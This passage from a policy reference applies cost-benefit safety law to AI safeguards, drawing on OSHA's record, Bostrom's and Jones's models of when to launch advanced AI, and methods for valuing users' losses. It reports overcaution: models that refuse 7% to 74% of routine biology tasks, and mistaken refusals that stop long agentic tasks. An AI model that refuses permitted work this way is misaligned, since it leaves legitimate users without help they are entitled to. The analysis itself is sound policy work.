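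OSHA set the vinyl chloride limit even though it had no evidence that any manufacturer had yet installed all the available controls, because it was unwilling to wait for certainty while workers' lives were at risk. The industry appealed, arguing that its costs would almost double. The judges upheld the rule, and one wrote that the companies "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities". One observer who sympathised with the government called the judges "three cheerleaders". Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* (1975) agreed that the medical evidence supported the limit, but called it disturbing that the court had spent so little time on whether companies could meet it.

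The cheerleaders were right. Manufacturers complied within 18 months, although OSHA had allowed seven years for the engineering work. They spent between $228m and $278m, about a quarter of the forecast. Their production capacity fell only modestly, and the Office of Technology Assessment found little evidence that they had struggled to supply their customers. (The spending figures come from a later survey of the companies themselves, which had little reason to make regulation look cheap.)

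### How steam removed the gas

New equipment is part of the explanation. When a manufacturer turns vinyl chloride into PVC, some of the gas doesn't react and stays trapped in the plastic, then escapes as workers dry, store and ship the product. Fred Krause of B. F. Goodrich described the company's solution at a government symposium in 1979, in *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Stripping of PVC Resins*. A pump sends wet PVC into a tall column, where it flows down while steam rises through it. The steam drives out the trapped gas and carries it to the top, where a condenser separates the two so that the company can recover the gas and reuse it.

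At some points in the old process, the plastic had contained up to 30,000 parts per million of trapped gas. After treatment, the dried plastic normally contained less than 1 part per million. OSHA's limit applied to the air, so treating the plastic in the column did not by itself bring a plant within the limit, but the treated plastic had little gas left to release.

Goodrich took about ten months to get from the first laboratory work to a final design, and another 12 months to finish installing columns at its five plants. A forecaster in early 1974 would have had good reason to leave this process out, because engineers generally believed that heating PVC to the necessary temperature would badly damage it.

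The steam column explains only part of the gap. OSHA had expected most of the measures that companies used, such as sealing leaks, improving ventilation, modifying the reactors and automating some of the work, so the forecast was probably too high even for known methods. The consultant and the industry had submitted their estimates after the public hearings, so outsiders had little chance to challenge them.

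The industry could also have used years of existing experience. Dow Chemical cut the limit in its own plants from 500 to 50 parts per million in 1961 and recommended that other manufacturers do the same, but none did. A competitor's experience operating a safeguard is much better evidence of its cost than a forecast. An AI developer that claims a filter would make its model much less useful should have to explain why a rival's model works with a similar filter.

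Keeping the gas in also had some value to the manufacturers. Tenneco's vice president said the industry was losing 5% of its product because it could not make its equipment airtight. The industry was processing 4.6 billion pounds of gas a year, so a 5% loss would be about 230 million pounds. Under HSE's rules, a duty-holder would have to subtract the value of any recovered gas from the cost of the measure.

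Other companies' costs depended on whether Goodrich would share its invention. It offered licences in 1975. Krause said it did so because the danger was so serious, and he was not sure it would have licensed the process otherwise. Another speaker at the symposium, James Gideon, complained that companies kept many of the most effective protections to themselves. AI developers face the same choice. If one of them invents a far more precise filter and licenses it, every other developer's estimate of filtering costs will be out of date.

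### What happened with seven other rules

Vinyl chloride is a famous case, so it is probably not typical. The Office of Technology Assessment compared forecasts with outcomes for eight OSHA rules. For several of them, it focused on the industry with the most at stake. The rows below use different years' dollars.

| Rule | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | About $1bn in total | $228m to $278m |
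| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 | $280m a year | $83m a year |
| Lead in smelters that recycle scrap, 1978 | $150m of investment | No more than $20m by early 1994, with air in most plants still over the limit |
| Ethylene oxide in hospitals, 1984 | $23.7m a year | Somewhat more |
| Formaldehyde in foundries, 1987 | $11.4m a year | $6m a year |
| Dust in grain stores and mills, 1987 | $41m to $69m a year | Unknown |
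| Sensors that start power presses, 1988 | Costs of $49m to $77m a year and savings of $182m | Almost nobody installed them |
| Platforms for maintaining tall buildings, 1989 | Net saving of $1.7m a year | Between a saving of $0.6m and a cost of $0.4m |

Industries clearly met the rule for much less than the forecast cost in only three of the eight cases: vinyl chloride, cotton dust and formaldehyde.

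The lead rule cost smelters little because they did not do most of the work it required, so it should not be counted as a fourth success. They mostly gave workers respirators and better washing facilities, and few installed all the required engineering controls. Workers had much less lead in their blood than before, partly because there was less lead in the environment generally, but the air in most plants did not even meet the old limit. An AI developer that reports a low-cost safeguard should likewise show that the safeguard was switched on, and for which customers.

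The lead case also shows the risk of counting on inventions. OSHA had expected a new type of smelter to make compliance easier, but the only American company that used it went bankrupt. A regulator that assumed every industry would find an invention like the steam column would sometimes impose much higher costs than it intended.

Textile mills met the cotton dust limit cheaply because foreign competition was pushing them to replace old machines, and the new ones were faster, needed fewer workers and also produced less dust. It is hard to say how much of that spending was for safety. Foundries mostly avoided new ventilation by buying low-formaldehyde resins, which were already on sale when OSHA wrote its formaldehyde rule.

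OSHA knew about both the new textile machines and the resins, but based its estimates on conventional ventilation and enclosure. It had to convince judges that industry could comply, and conventional equipment was the easiest to defend in court. A high estimate was the cautious choice for OSHA, because an industry that could afford the expensive method could also afford a cheaper one. But in the gross disproportion test, a duty-holder that prices only the expensive method finds it easier to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate, so an inspector should ask what the cheapest effective method would cost.

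### When the forecast was too low

Hospitals that sterilised equipment with ethylene oxide spent more than OSHA expected, partly because OSHA had allowed nothing for changes to their existing ventilation. Many also reduced exposure well below the legal limit because they still worried about workers' health and feared lawsuits. Most of that extra spending was not a cost of the rule. Similarly, if an AI developer's lawyers make a filter stricter than safety requires, HSE would call the additional refusals gold plating.

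The few foundries that improved their ventilation to control formaldehyde spent substantially more on it than OSHA had predicted. OSHA overestimated the total cost only because most foundries chose the resins instead. Estimates can also rise before any work starts, as they did for the new train protection system on Britain's railways.

The power press rule is the most similar of the eight to an AI safeguard because it concerned a function that users wanted. A power press stamps metal into shape, and American workers had to operate a switch to start each stroke. Some presses in Europe used an electronic sensor instead, which raised output and may have made the work safer. OSHA allowed these sensors if an independent organisation certified the design and checked that the equipment kept working.

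No organisation volunteered to certify the sensors, because insurers and other potential certifiers thought the fees would not make up for the risk of being sued by injured workers. On OSHA's figures, factories therefore lost between $105m and $133m a year, which is the expected savings of $182m less the $49m to $77m that the sensors would have cost. They later recovered some of this by fitting a different device that needed no certificate. OSHA had counted the certifier's fees as a cost of the safeguard, but the actual cost was that factories could not use the sensors.

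AI safeguards could fail in the same way. A law might allow a model to run advanced security tests only after an independent evaluator approved its controls. If evaluators feared being sued after an attack, they might all refuse the work. The condition would then amount to a ban, though no one had intended one or estimated its costs.

### How often forecasts are too high

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared forecast and actual costs for a larger group of 25 environmental and workplace rules. The forecasts overestimated the total cost of 12 rules and underestimated it for six. Overestimates were twice as common as underestimates but made up slightly less than half of the sample. These counts would not justify cutting every forecast to a quarter of its value.

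Many of the errors were about how much a rule would achieve, which affects benefits as well as costs. Suppose a regulator expects a rule to cost £100m and prevent 1,000 injuries, but some companies ignore it, so it costs £60m and prevents 600. The forecast of total cost was far too high, but each prevented injury still cost £100,000, so the result of the gross disproportion test would be the same. For ordinary rules, regulators overestimated the cost per unit of pollution or exposure removed about as often as they underestimated it.

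In the journal version of the study, published the following year, Harrington and colleagues attributed the errors in quantity to incomplete compliance and to the difficulty of knowing what would have happened without the rule. Where the cost per unit had been overestimated, unexpected inventions appeared to be an important reason, especially for rules that use economic incentives, such as a pollution charge, which leave companies free to choose the cheapest method.

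Forecasts of benefits can also be too high, so correcting only the cost side of a calculation would introduce a new error. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, summarised later reviews of 22 rules or requirements by Resources for the Future, the research group where Harrington and his colleagues worked. Forecasts overestimated the benefits by at least 25% in ten cases, were fairly accurate in six and were too low in six. In the chemical plant example from HSE's checklist, halving both the cost and the benefit would leave the company's duty unchanged.

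The choice of cases may also distort the counts. Researchers may be drawn to rules that caused a famous argument, which probably makes overestimates look more common than they are. They also need records of what companies spent, so they can't study rules that a regulator abandoned because the forecast cost was too high. Some of those rules might have turned out cheap, in which case the counts miss those overestimates.

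Averaging the ratios of forecast to actual cost can also mislead. If one rule costs half its forecast and another costs twice its forecast, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their average is 1.25. A reader might conclude that regulators overestimate costs by 25%, even though the two errors are equal and opposite.

Self-interest explains some of the errors, but it is hard to say how many. In six of the eight cases that the Office of Technology Assessment studied, industry representatives argued that compliance would pose unworkable problems. OSHA judged that its rules were technically achievable in all eight and was clearly right in seven. Companies may have exaggerated deliberately, or their engineers may have priced only the methods they knew. An inspector doesn't have to decide which, because in either case an estimate from a company that has not yet tried to solve the problem is likely to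 leave out the cheapest solution.

### Which AI costs can engineering reduce?

Customers did not want the vinyl chloride that leaked into the air, so manufacturers could remove it without depriving anyone of a benefit. Many mistaken refusals by an AI model are similar in that nobody benefits from them. For example, a nerve agent filter might block a question about washing pesticide off a child's coat. A more precise filter would let the model answer without helping an attacker.

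Legitimate users want the functions that a developer withholds on purpose, and a better filter can't tell these users from attackers who ask in the same words. When Anthropic narrowed its biology filter, for example, students and patients benefited but professional researchers did not. A developer could check researchers' identities, but that would add paperwork and delay.

We can divide the users' loss in the same way for the invented nerve agent filter from the start of this reference. The filter prevents £1m of harm a year, costs £2m to run and costs users £15m. Suppose that £12m of the users' loss comes from mistakes and £3m from research questions the filter blocks on purpose, and that a year of engineering then removes three quarters of the mistakes.

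| Yearly cost | At launch | A year later | With no mistakes at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the filter | £2m | £2m | £2m |
| Mistaken refusals | £12m | £3m | £0 |
| Research questions blocked on purpose | £3m | £3m | £3m |
| Total | £17m | £8m | £5m |

If users' losses count and the disproportion factor is 10, the developer may decline the filter at launch but must fit it a year later. At a factor of 3, the developer may decline even a filter that never makes a mistake. Whether better engineering changes the decision therefore depends on the factor and on how much of the loss is deliberate. An inspector cannot work this out if the developer reports only the £17m.

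The costs of AI safeguards can also rise. Unlike vinyl chloride in a steam column, attackers learn to get round filters, and a developer may have to respond by blocking more, as Anthropic did when it brought Fable 5 back into service. The loss to users can grow even if the filter stays the same. If a new model's answers are worth twice as much to users, refusing 1 harmless question in 100 deprives them of twice as much value as before.

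### Refusal rates that can't be compared

A claim that an AI safeguard has become less burdensome for users is only as reliable as the measurements behind it. Suppose 1 request in 100 concerns chemistry, and a filter wrongly blocks 10% of those requests and no others. The developer can truthfully report that the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of all requests, but the 10% figure would be more useful to a chemistry teacher.

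If the developer reported mistaken refusals as 10% of chemistry questions last year and 0.1% of all traffic this year, the filter would seem a hundred times better even if it hadn't changed. To show a real improvement, the developer would have to run both versions on the same requests and check that the new one stops as many attacks, since the easiest way to reduce mistaken refusals is to refuse less.

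The gap between the test scores of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models was smaller in November than in September, but both the models and the tests had changed, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the alignment tax fell.

### Testing the forecast

The vinyl chloride forecast was wrong by a factor of about 4, an error of the size that HSE warns about. A duty-holder can show how much such an error would matter by dividing its ratio of costs to benefits by the disproportion factor. For the nerve agent filter at launch, 17 divided by 10 is 1.7, so the decision to decline it would be wrong if the developer had overestimated the costs by a factor of more than 1.7, which is a narrow margin. If the ratio were 60, the decision would be wrong only if the developer had overestimated the costs by a factor of more than 6, a larger error than the one for vinyl chloride.

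Because the duty-holder has to prove gross disproportion, a narrow margin should count against it. The hospitals' ventilation costs show that forecasts can also be wrong in the other direction, so an inspector should ask about those errors too, and should test the estimate of harm prevented in the same way.

An estimate should also be dated. The evidence behind OSHA's power press rule was about four years old when the rule took effect, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought an update would probably have revealed the problem with certifiers. OSHA based its forecast for building platforms on a study from 1983 and published the rule in 1989, as a long boom in office construction was ending. Estimates for AI models can go out of date sooner, even within four months. A developer's estimate should therefore identify the model, the version of the filter and the requests used to test it.

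A correct decision to reject a measure can also become outdated quickly. In 1984, some experts wanted OSHA to limit ethylene oxide to about 0.1 parts per million. OSHA set the limit at 1 part per million because no instrument could reliably measure less. Better instruments appeared soon afterwards, and OSHA's reason for rejecting the lower limit largely disappeared. A developer that rejects a filter because it can't tell students from attackers should have to reconsider when a better filter becomes available.

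For software, the developer can often replace the forecast with a trial. It can run a new filter on real requests without blocking any, and record which ones the filter would have blocked. An independent evaluator can then judge how many of a sample of those were harmless. If the filter would have blocked 2,000 requests in a week, and 450 of a random sample of 500 were harmless, it would have blocked about 1,800 harmless requests. This doesn't show how much the answers were worth to users, or whether they would have found them elsewhere, but it is far better evidence than anyone had about the cost of vinyl chloride controls in 1974.

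A developer can also fit the filter for three months and measure the results, because a filter is much easier to remove than a steam column. If users lose more than expected, the developer can loosen the filter or apply to remove it after the three months. Being able to reverse the decision is a good reason to require a trial when the forecast is close to the limit. It is a weaker reason when customers would have to rebuild their own software around the restriction, because some of their loss would continue after the trial.

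## The benefits lost if safety measures delay advanced AI

Some of the largest losses that people attribute to AI safety measures are benefits that don't exist yet. If advanced AI will cure diseases, a measure that delays it by a month also delays the cures, and people they could have saved will die. Such a loss is much harder to forecast than the cost of cleaning up a PVC plant, because nobody knows whether the benefit will arrive.

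### The case against waiting

*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI could greatly advance biology and neuroscience, speed up economic development and help to keep the peace, as he recalls in *The Adolescence of Technology*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that cures for most major diseases could come within 5 to 10 years. Delay matters to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

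In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that never building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would not make the world safe, because 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering surgery. The operation might kill her tomorrow, but the disease will kill her if she keeps delaying it.

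His simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately then raises average life expectancy if

(1 − chance that it kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any chance below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

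An average doesn't show how the years are distributed among people. By the same arithmetic, killing 97 of every 100 people would be worthwhile if the other three lived for 1,400 years each, because that averages 42 years per person. Bostrom uses the calculation only as a starting point, and some of his later models allow for people who value their first extra decades more than their last.

### How long Bostrom's model would wait

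People can choose when to launch as well as whether to. Bostrom's timing model has four steps:

1. Until the launch, 2.5% of people die each year (1 in 40). Call this rate m₀.
2. After a successful launch, 0.07% die each year (1 in 1,400). Call this m₁.
3. A launch today would kill everyone with some probability, and safety work reduces that probability by a fixed share each year. A cut of 10% a year corresponds to a continuous rate, r, of 0.105.
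4. The best launch date is the one that gives people alive today the most years of life on average.

Waiting another month makes the launch safer, but some people die before it comes. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

Rearranging Bostrom's formula for the waiting time gives the risk threshold for launching. With safety improving by 10% a year, the threshold is 0.0243 ÷ 0.1304, or 18.6%. If the risk starts at 20%, it reaches that level after about eight months. Launching is then the best choice under the model, despite a nearly one in five chance of killing everyone.

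The answer also depends on how people value their future years. For the same 20% starting risk and 10% yearly improvement, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits:

| Assumption about future years of life | Best wait |
|---|---|
| They count equally, however distant | 8.1 months |
| They count for 3% less with each year that passes | 2.6 years |
| As above, and life after the launch is twice as good | None |
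| As above, but extra years matter less to people who already have many | 1.1 years |

The assumed death rate matters even more. The 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people, which is less than a third of the model's 2.5%. A constant 2.5% gives the right average lifespan, but it has far too many people dying in the first few years. With 0.76%, the formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months. Eleven years is a little too long, because today's population will die faster as it ages, but a delay of several years would still look reasonable.

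Bostrom's more detailed models favour pausing late. Researchers can probably learn most about safety once they have the finished system to test, so he assumes the risk falls fast at first and then more slowly. In one version it falls 70% a year for about four months, then 25% for a year, and 5% or less after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, when the fast progress ends. This supports holding back a finished model for testing more than it supports slowing every stage of research. Bostrom does not offer his results as policy advice, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work to less scrupulous developers.

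### Growth is a weaker reason to hurry

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should use an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. He supposes that each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. A 1% risk therefore means an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should use the AI. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and society should stop at once.

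People value their lives more as they get richer, so even at 1% society should eventually stop. In the model, this happens when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that comes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which Jones measures with γ.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (loses value slowly) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
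| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 (loses value fast) | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works. He also finds that if AI reduces death rates as well as raising incomes, a large risk of extinction can be worth taking even when γ is high, because the gain and the risk are both measured in years of life. The argument that delay loses benefits therefore depends mostly on cures. A developer that can show a safeguard will lead to deaths has a stronger case than one that says it will slow economic growth.

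Small technical details can also change these models' results. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's work to ask when society should pause AI. Houlden later found an error that had kept the program from finding the best overall answer. With the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

Developers can sometimes shorten a safety delay by spending more. If more staff and computers would let a developer finish its safety tests in one month instead of three, the other two months are unnecessary, and HSE would not let a duty-holder count them in the gross disproportion test. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, calculated that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing this risk would be justified in most of the cases he modelled, even with no weight given to future generations. For the United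 States, that is over $310bn a year (Stanford GSB, 2026). Jones notes that the country gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom's 2026 model includes only people alive today, whereas his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* also included everyone who might ever live. He estimated that the stars in our region of the universe could support so many people that over ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second we delay settling it.

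Bostrom argued that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though this sounds like an overwhelming argument for speed. Any delay people can cause will last years or decades, while galaxies last billions of years, and extinction would lose all of that time. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so he concluded that reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

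The two papers differ mainly in whose lives they count. In 2003 Bostrom had already considered someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. He wrote that such a person has to balance the danger of extinction against the danger that people alive today will die of old age before the technology arrives.

British safety practice falls between these positions. HSE's hypothetical chemical plant runs for 25 years, and some of the workers in its last year would not have been born when it opened. HSE counts their deaths like any others. Counting trillions of people whose existence depends on the decision would be a large step beyond that.

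Even people alive today have conflicting interests. Bostrom accepts that old, ill and poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young, comfortable people do, but a launch that goes wrong would kill all of them. People who think disaster is likely also see the risk differently. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, calls Bostrom's support for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that selfish people who want to survive should accept bigger gambles than humanity as a whole, which is a reason not to leave the decision to a few executives.

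### When a postponed cure is a lost one

Under HSE's rule on deferred production, a duty-holder can't count postponed output, such as oil that can be extracted later, as lost. Delaying a cure also postpones most of its benefit to society, but the lives lost during the delay can't be recovered. Suppose a disease kills 12,000 people a year and AI finds a cure that doctors will use for centuries. If the cure comes a month late, nearly all of its benefit is still to come, but 1,000 people who would have lived have died.

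A developer might call those 1,000 deaths a transferred risk and ask to subtract them from the safeguard's benefit. HSE's baseline makes that difficult, because the disease has no cure and the delay leaves the patients no worse off than they are now.

This classification matters a great deal in Bostrom's model. The model gives equal weight to deaths from waiting and deaths from a failed launch, which makes the best wait eight months. If deaths from waiting were part of the sacrifice, and reductions in the launch risk counted ten times as much (HSE's highest factor), the best wait would be about 21 years.

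A slowdown may also delay benefits less than the word suggests. In 2026, AI researchers and executives signed an open letter about pacing AI development. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes a post by Dean Ball, a signatory, who says that most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* counts new cures among the benefits at stake, but interprets the letter as a call to build the option of slowing down. Building that option need not delay any cures unless someone uses it.

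### Amodei's "extra year or two"

Amodei now supports slowing down despite his hopes for medicine. He argues that "an extra year or two" before models become critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers spent it on getting models to behave as intended. In 2023 he saw little sense in a pause because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time, which is close to Bostrom's reason for pausing late.

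He also sees drawbacks to slowing down. He thinks not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. His argument for the extra year or two depends on what researchers could do with the time, such as learn how models work internally and test them for longer.

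A rough calculation suggests that slowing down could be worthwhile. If advanced AI could prevent one death in ten, a two-year delay would result in about 12 million more deaths. The delay would save as many lives on average if it reduced the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by 0.15 percentage points. Amodei evidently expects a much larger reduction. The calculation may also overstate the deaths caused by a delay, because biologists could keep using existing models in the meantime.

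In November he repeated that stopping AI development would be "infeasible and undesirable", partly because of its benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that developers can change the odds. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement, and wants to pause AI research as soon as possible. On the same assumption about deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 62 million deaths, which a 0.76 percentage point reduction in risk would offset. Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree mostly about how quickly safety research can reduce the risk and whether other countries would slow down too.

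### A £100bn benefit, one month late

An invented example shows how a developer might bring delayed benefits into the gross disproportion test. Suppose that advanced AI would bring £100bn of benefits a year, and safety measures delay it by a month. The headline loss is a twelfth of £100bn, or £8.3bn. But the benefit may have only a 10% chance of arriving, and the safeguard in question may be responsible for only 20% of the delay. The expected loss is then

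£8.3bn × 10% × 20% = about £167m.

At a disproportion factor of 10, a cost that large would still excuse the developer from adopting a safeguard that prevented £16m of harm. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| No change | £167m |
| The benefit is £10bn a year | £17m |
| The delay is a week | £38m |
| The benefit has a 1% chance of arriving | £17m |
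| The benefit has a 50% chance of arriving | £833m |
| The safeguard causes 5% of the delay | £42m |
| The safeguard causes the whole delay | £833m |
| The benefit lasts ten years from whenever it starts | £58m |

The last row applies HSE's rule on deferred production. If people get the full £1,000bn whenever the ten years begin, a month's delay costs only the interest, which at 3.5% a year is £2.9bn before applying the two percentages. That would be a fair way to treat higher incomes, but not the deaths of patients who can't survive the delay.

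The expected loss can vary by a factor of 100,000 when several assumptions change together. It is about £420,000 with a £10bn benefit, a 1% chance and a 5% share of the delay, and about £42bn with a £1,000bn benefit, a 50% chance and the whole delay.

The safeguard's share of the delay is hard to establish because delays overlap. If a security review will hold up a model until Friday, cancelling a filter test that ends on Wednesday won't bring the release forward. An inspector should therefore ask how many days earlier the developer would have released the model without the safeguard. In the example, 20% means about six days. Releasing the model six days earlier may not bring a cure six days earlier, because, as Bostrom notes, many medical innovations must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach patients around the world.

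The £167m also leaves out the benefits the safeguard protects. Suppose the £100bn a year would last for 20 years, for a total of £2,000bn, unless a disaster ended it. A 10% chance of that total is worth £200bn, which is 1,200 times the £167m. The safeguard therefore makes up for its delay if it removes a 1 in 1,200 chance of such a disaster, even without counting the deaths the disaster would cause. A smaller accident might lead governments to suspend advanced models, which could delay the same benefits for longer than the safeguard did.

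### What evidence would let the benefit count

HSE's rule counts only the duty-holder's costs, so the £167m would be irrelevant except for any part that reached the developer as income. The evidence matters if a court or regulator takes a wider view. The judge in *Humphrey* did consider the pace of reconstruction in Iraq, but Lady Justice Hale's approach in the ambulance case suggests a developer would need to identify particular people who would lose out because of the delay.

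Suppose a laboratory is running the final trial of a treatment for a fatal lung disease, and a new filter stops its model from analysing the results. The laboratory can say how many patients die each month, how well the treatment worked in earlier trials and how much longer the analysis will take without the model. A court could weigh that loss much as it would weigh an ambulance patient's need for speed, but it would find it much harder to weigh a claim that the developer's next model will end cancer.

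Developers could strengthen weaker claims by forecasting each year which treatments their models will help produce, and by when. Evaluators could then check how many arrived on time. If only one in ten of a company's past forecasts came true, it should not expect a regulator to accept that its next one has a 50% chance. The company should also show that the researchers developing these treatments could not use the model without a public release. Anthropic already gives some vetted scientists functions that it withholds from the public. If those scientists can look for cures before the public release, delaying it may delay few cures.

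Developers could fairly object that many of the harms are just as speculative as the benefits. Even Binder, who found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble, called any such estimate "very speculative". A regulator that counts a 1% chance of disaster but ignores a 10% chance of cures has largely decided the result in advance.

The same rules should therefore apply when estimating benefits and risks. Each side should have to explain how the outcome would come about, give a range of probabilities and say what evidence would change them. Both estimates should also be for the same model. Jones observes that AI seems most dangerous in the cases where it would raise living standards most. A developer that claims its next model has a 10% chance of designing cures should assess how much a model with those abilities could help someone make a weapon, instead of relying on tests of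 today's weaker model.

There is a good case for treating the benefits lost to delay and the risk of disaster differently when evidence is lacking. The *Edwards* test puts the burden of proof on the duty-holder, which created the risk and stands to profit from it. Most of a delayed benefit will also be available later, while a disaster could end it permanently. This second reason doesn't apply to a patient who is dying now, so a regulator should be readier to make an exception for an identified treatment than for economic growth or cures in general.

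## How to value lost AI functionality and who bears the loss

Users' losses are easier to estimate when a safeguard removes something a model can already do than when it delays a cure that may never arrive. They are still much harder to estimate than the cost of a steam column. A PVC manufacturer that installed one was invoiced for it and knew most of the cost by the time it was running. The losses from unanswered questions fall on many users, recur for as long as the safeguard operates, and seldom have a price. They can also shrink quickly if the developer adjusts the filter.

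A developer that wants to count users' losses therefore needs a method that an inspector can check. It could work through five steps:

1. Count the legitimate tasks that the safeguard blocks or spoils.
2. Find out what users do instead.
3. Value whatever they still lose.
4. Subtract what vetted access restores.
5. Record who bears the rest.

### Counting tasks and finding substitutes

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave 61 routine biology tasks from published research to 16 combinations of an AI model and the software that runs it. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the tasks. To turn such a rate into a number of lost tasks, a developer also needs to know how often biologists ask for this kind of work, which it can find in its own logs. These rates would overstate refusals across biology in general, because many of the tasks contained words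 likely to trigger a filter. One task involved designing molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as a scientist developing an antivenom might.

Counting refused requests can also understate the loss. When a model works through a long task by itself, a refusal at any step can stop the whole task. If tasks have 20 steps and each step has a 2% chance of a mistaken refusal, about a third of the tasks will fail, even though the developer can truthfully report a refusal rate of 2%.

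Developers can avoid some of these losses without giving up the protection. *BioTIER* (2026), a comparison of 52 models, concludes that models can refuse more requests in high-risk areas of biology without refusing more in the rest of the subject.

Many users whose request is refused can try another company's model. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied card payments by 174 million consumers and found that the major AI companies kept only 20% to 45% of their paying customers for a year. Consumers cared much less about which provider they used than about having AI at all, and increasingly treated the services as close substitutes. This suggests that users can recover much of what one company's filter takes away if a rival will answer the question. All four companies in the biology test had filters, but their refusal rates varied so widely that many biologists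 could probably have gained by switching.

A substitute seldom restores the full value, because finding it takes time. If an answer is worth £10 to a biologist whose time is worth £20 an hour, and she spends an extra 15 minutes finding it in a textbook, she recovers only £5.

Developers can learn something about substitution from what users do after a refusal. AI models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a question in one conversation and answer it in another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this variation to estimate how refusals affect whether users send another message. In seven of 13 pairings of a model with a set of conversations, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

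A developer could easily overestimate how many users refusals drive away, because people who ask risky questions tend to leave sooner even when the model answers them. The method corrects for this. For one model, a simple comparison suggested that refusals reduced the share of users who continued by 21 percentage points, but after accounting for the kind of question, Kireyev put the reduction at about 3 points.

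But leaving a conversation does not show that a user lost the benefit. The user may have given up or may be reading the answer on another website, and other users may stay without getting useful help. In one set of conversations, 78% of the messages that people typed after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request, and some of those people were deliberately probing the model's limits. The conversations also came from older models and from sites popular with enthusiasts and testers, so the percentages may not apply to a current consumer service.

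A developer could instead follow a few users closely. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) had ten people who frequently used AI language models at work keep diaries for four days without them. Ten people are too few to give a reliable recovery rate, but unlike the logs, diaries can record how long a substitute took and whether it was any good.

### What users would pay, and what they would accept

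Economists have two main ways to value what remains. *Willingness to pay* is the most someone would pay to get something. *Willingness to accept* is the smallest payment they would take to give up something they already have, and it is usually higher. *Consumer surplus* is willingness to pay minus the price. A programmer who would pay up to £50 a month for a model that costs £20 a month has a surplus of £30 a month.

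Willingness to accept fits better when a new filter removes a function users already have, because they are losing something, while willingness to pay fits better when the developer never released the function. HSE makes a similar distinction when it measures risk and sacrifice from the present situation.

Willingness to pay also depends on how much money people have. A tenant with £5 left until Friday can't offer £100 for legal advice, even if it would save her home. If a developer valued the advice at £5, that figure would reflect her poverty as much as what she loses without the advice.

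People may also misstate what they would pay, especially if they think a low figure will get them a lower price. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked participants for the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants, then picked one assistant at random. Anyone who had bid at least the cost of providing that assistant could buy it at cost. A bid could not change the price, so bidding too low risked missing a bargain, and bidding too high risked paying more than the assistant was worth to the participant. A developer could run the same exercise with filtered and unfiltered versions of one model and compare the bids.

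Another method is to price individual features. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), each respondent chose six times between two hypothetical AI plans or neither. The plans differed in price and in how the company handled data, for example whether people reviewed users' conversations. The researchers estimated how strongly each feature and each dollar affected the choices, then divided the feature's effect by the dollar's effect to get the feature's value in dollars. If a filter makes a plan less attractive by the same amount as a £1.50 rise in the monthly price, users lose about £1.50 a month from it. This method is similar to the patient preference studies that FDA uses. Its main weakness for AI is that few users know how often they would meet a refusal.

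### How much generative AI is worth to its users

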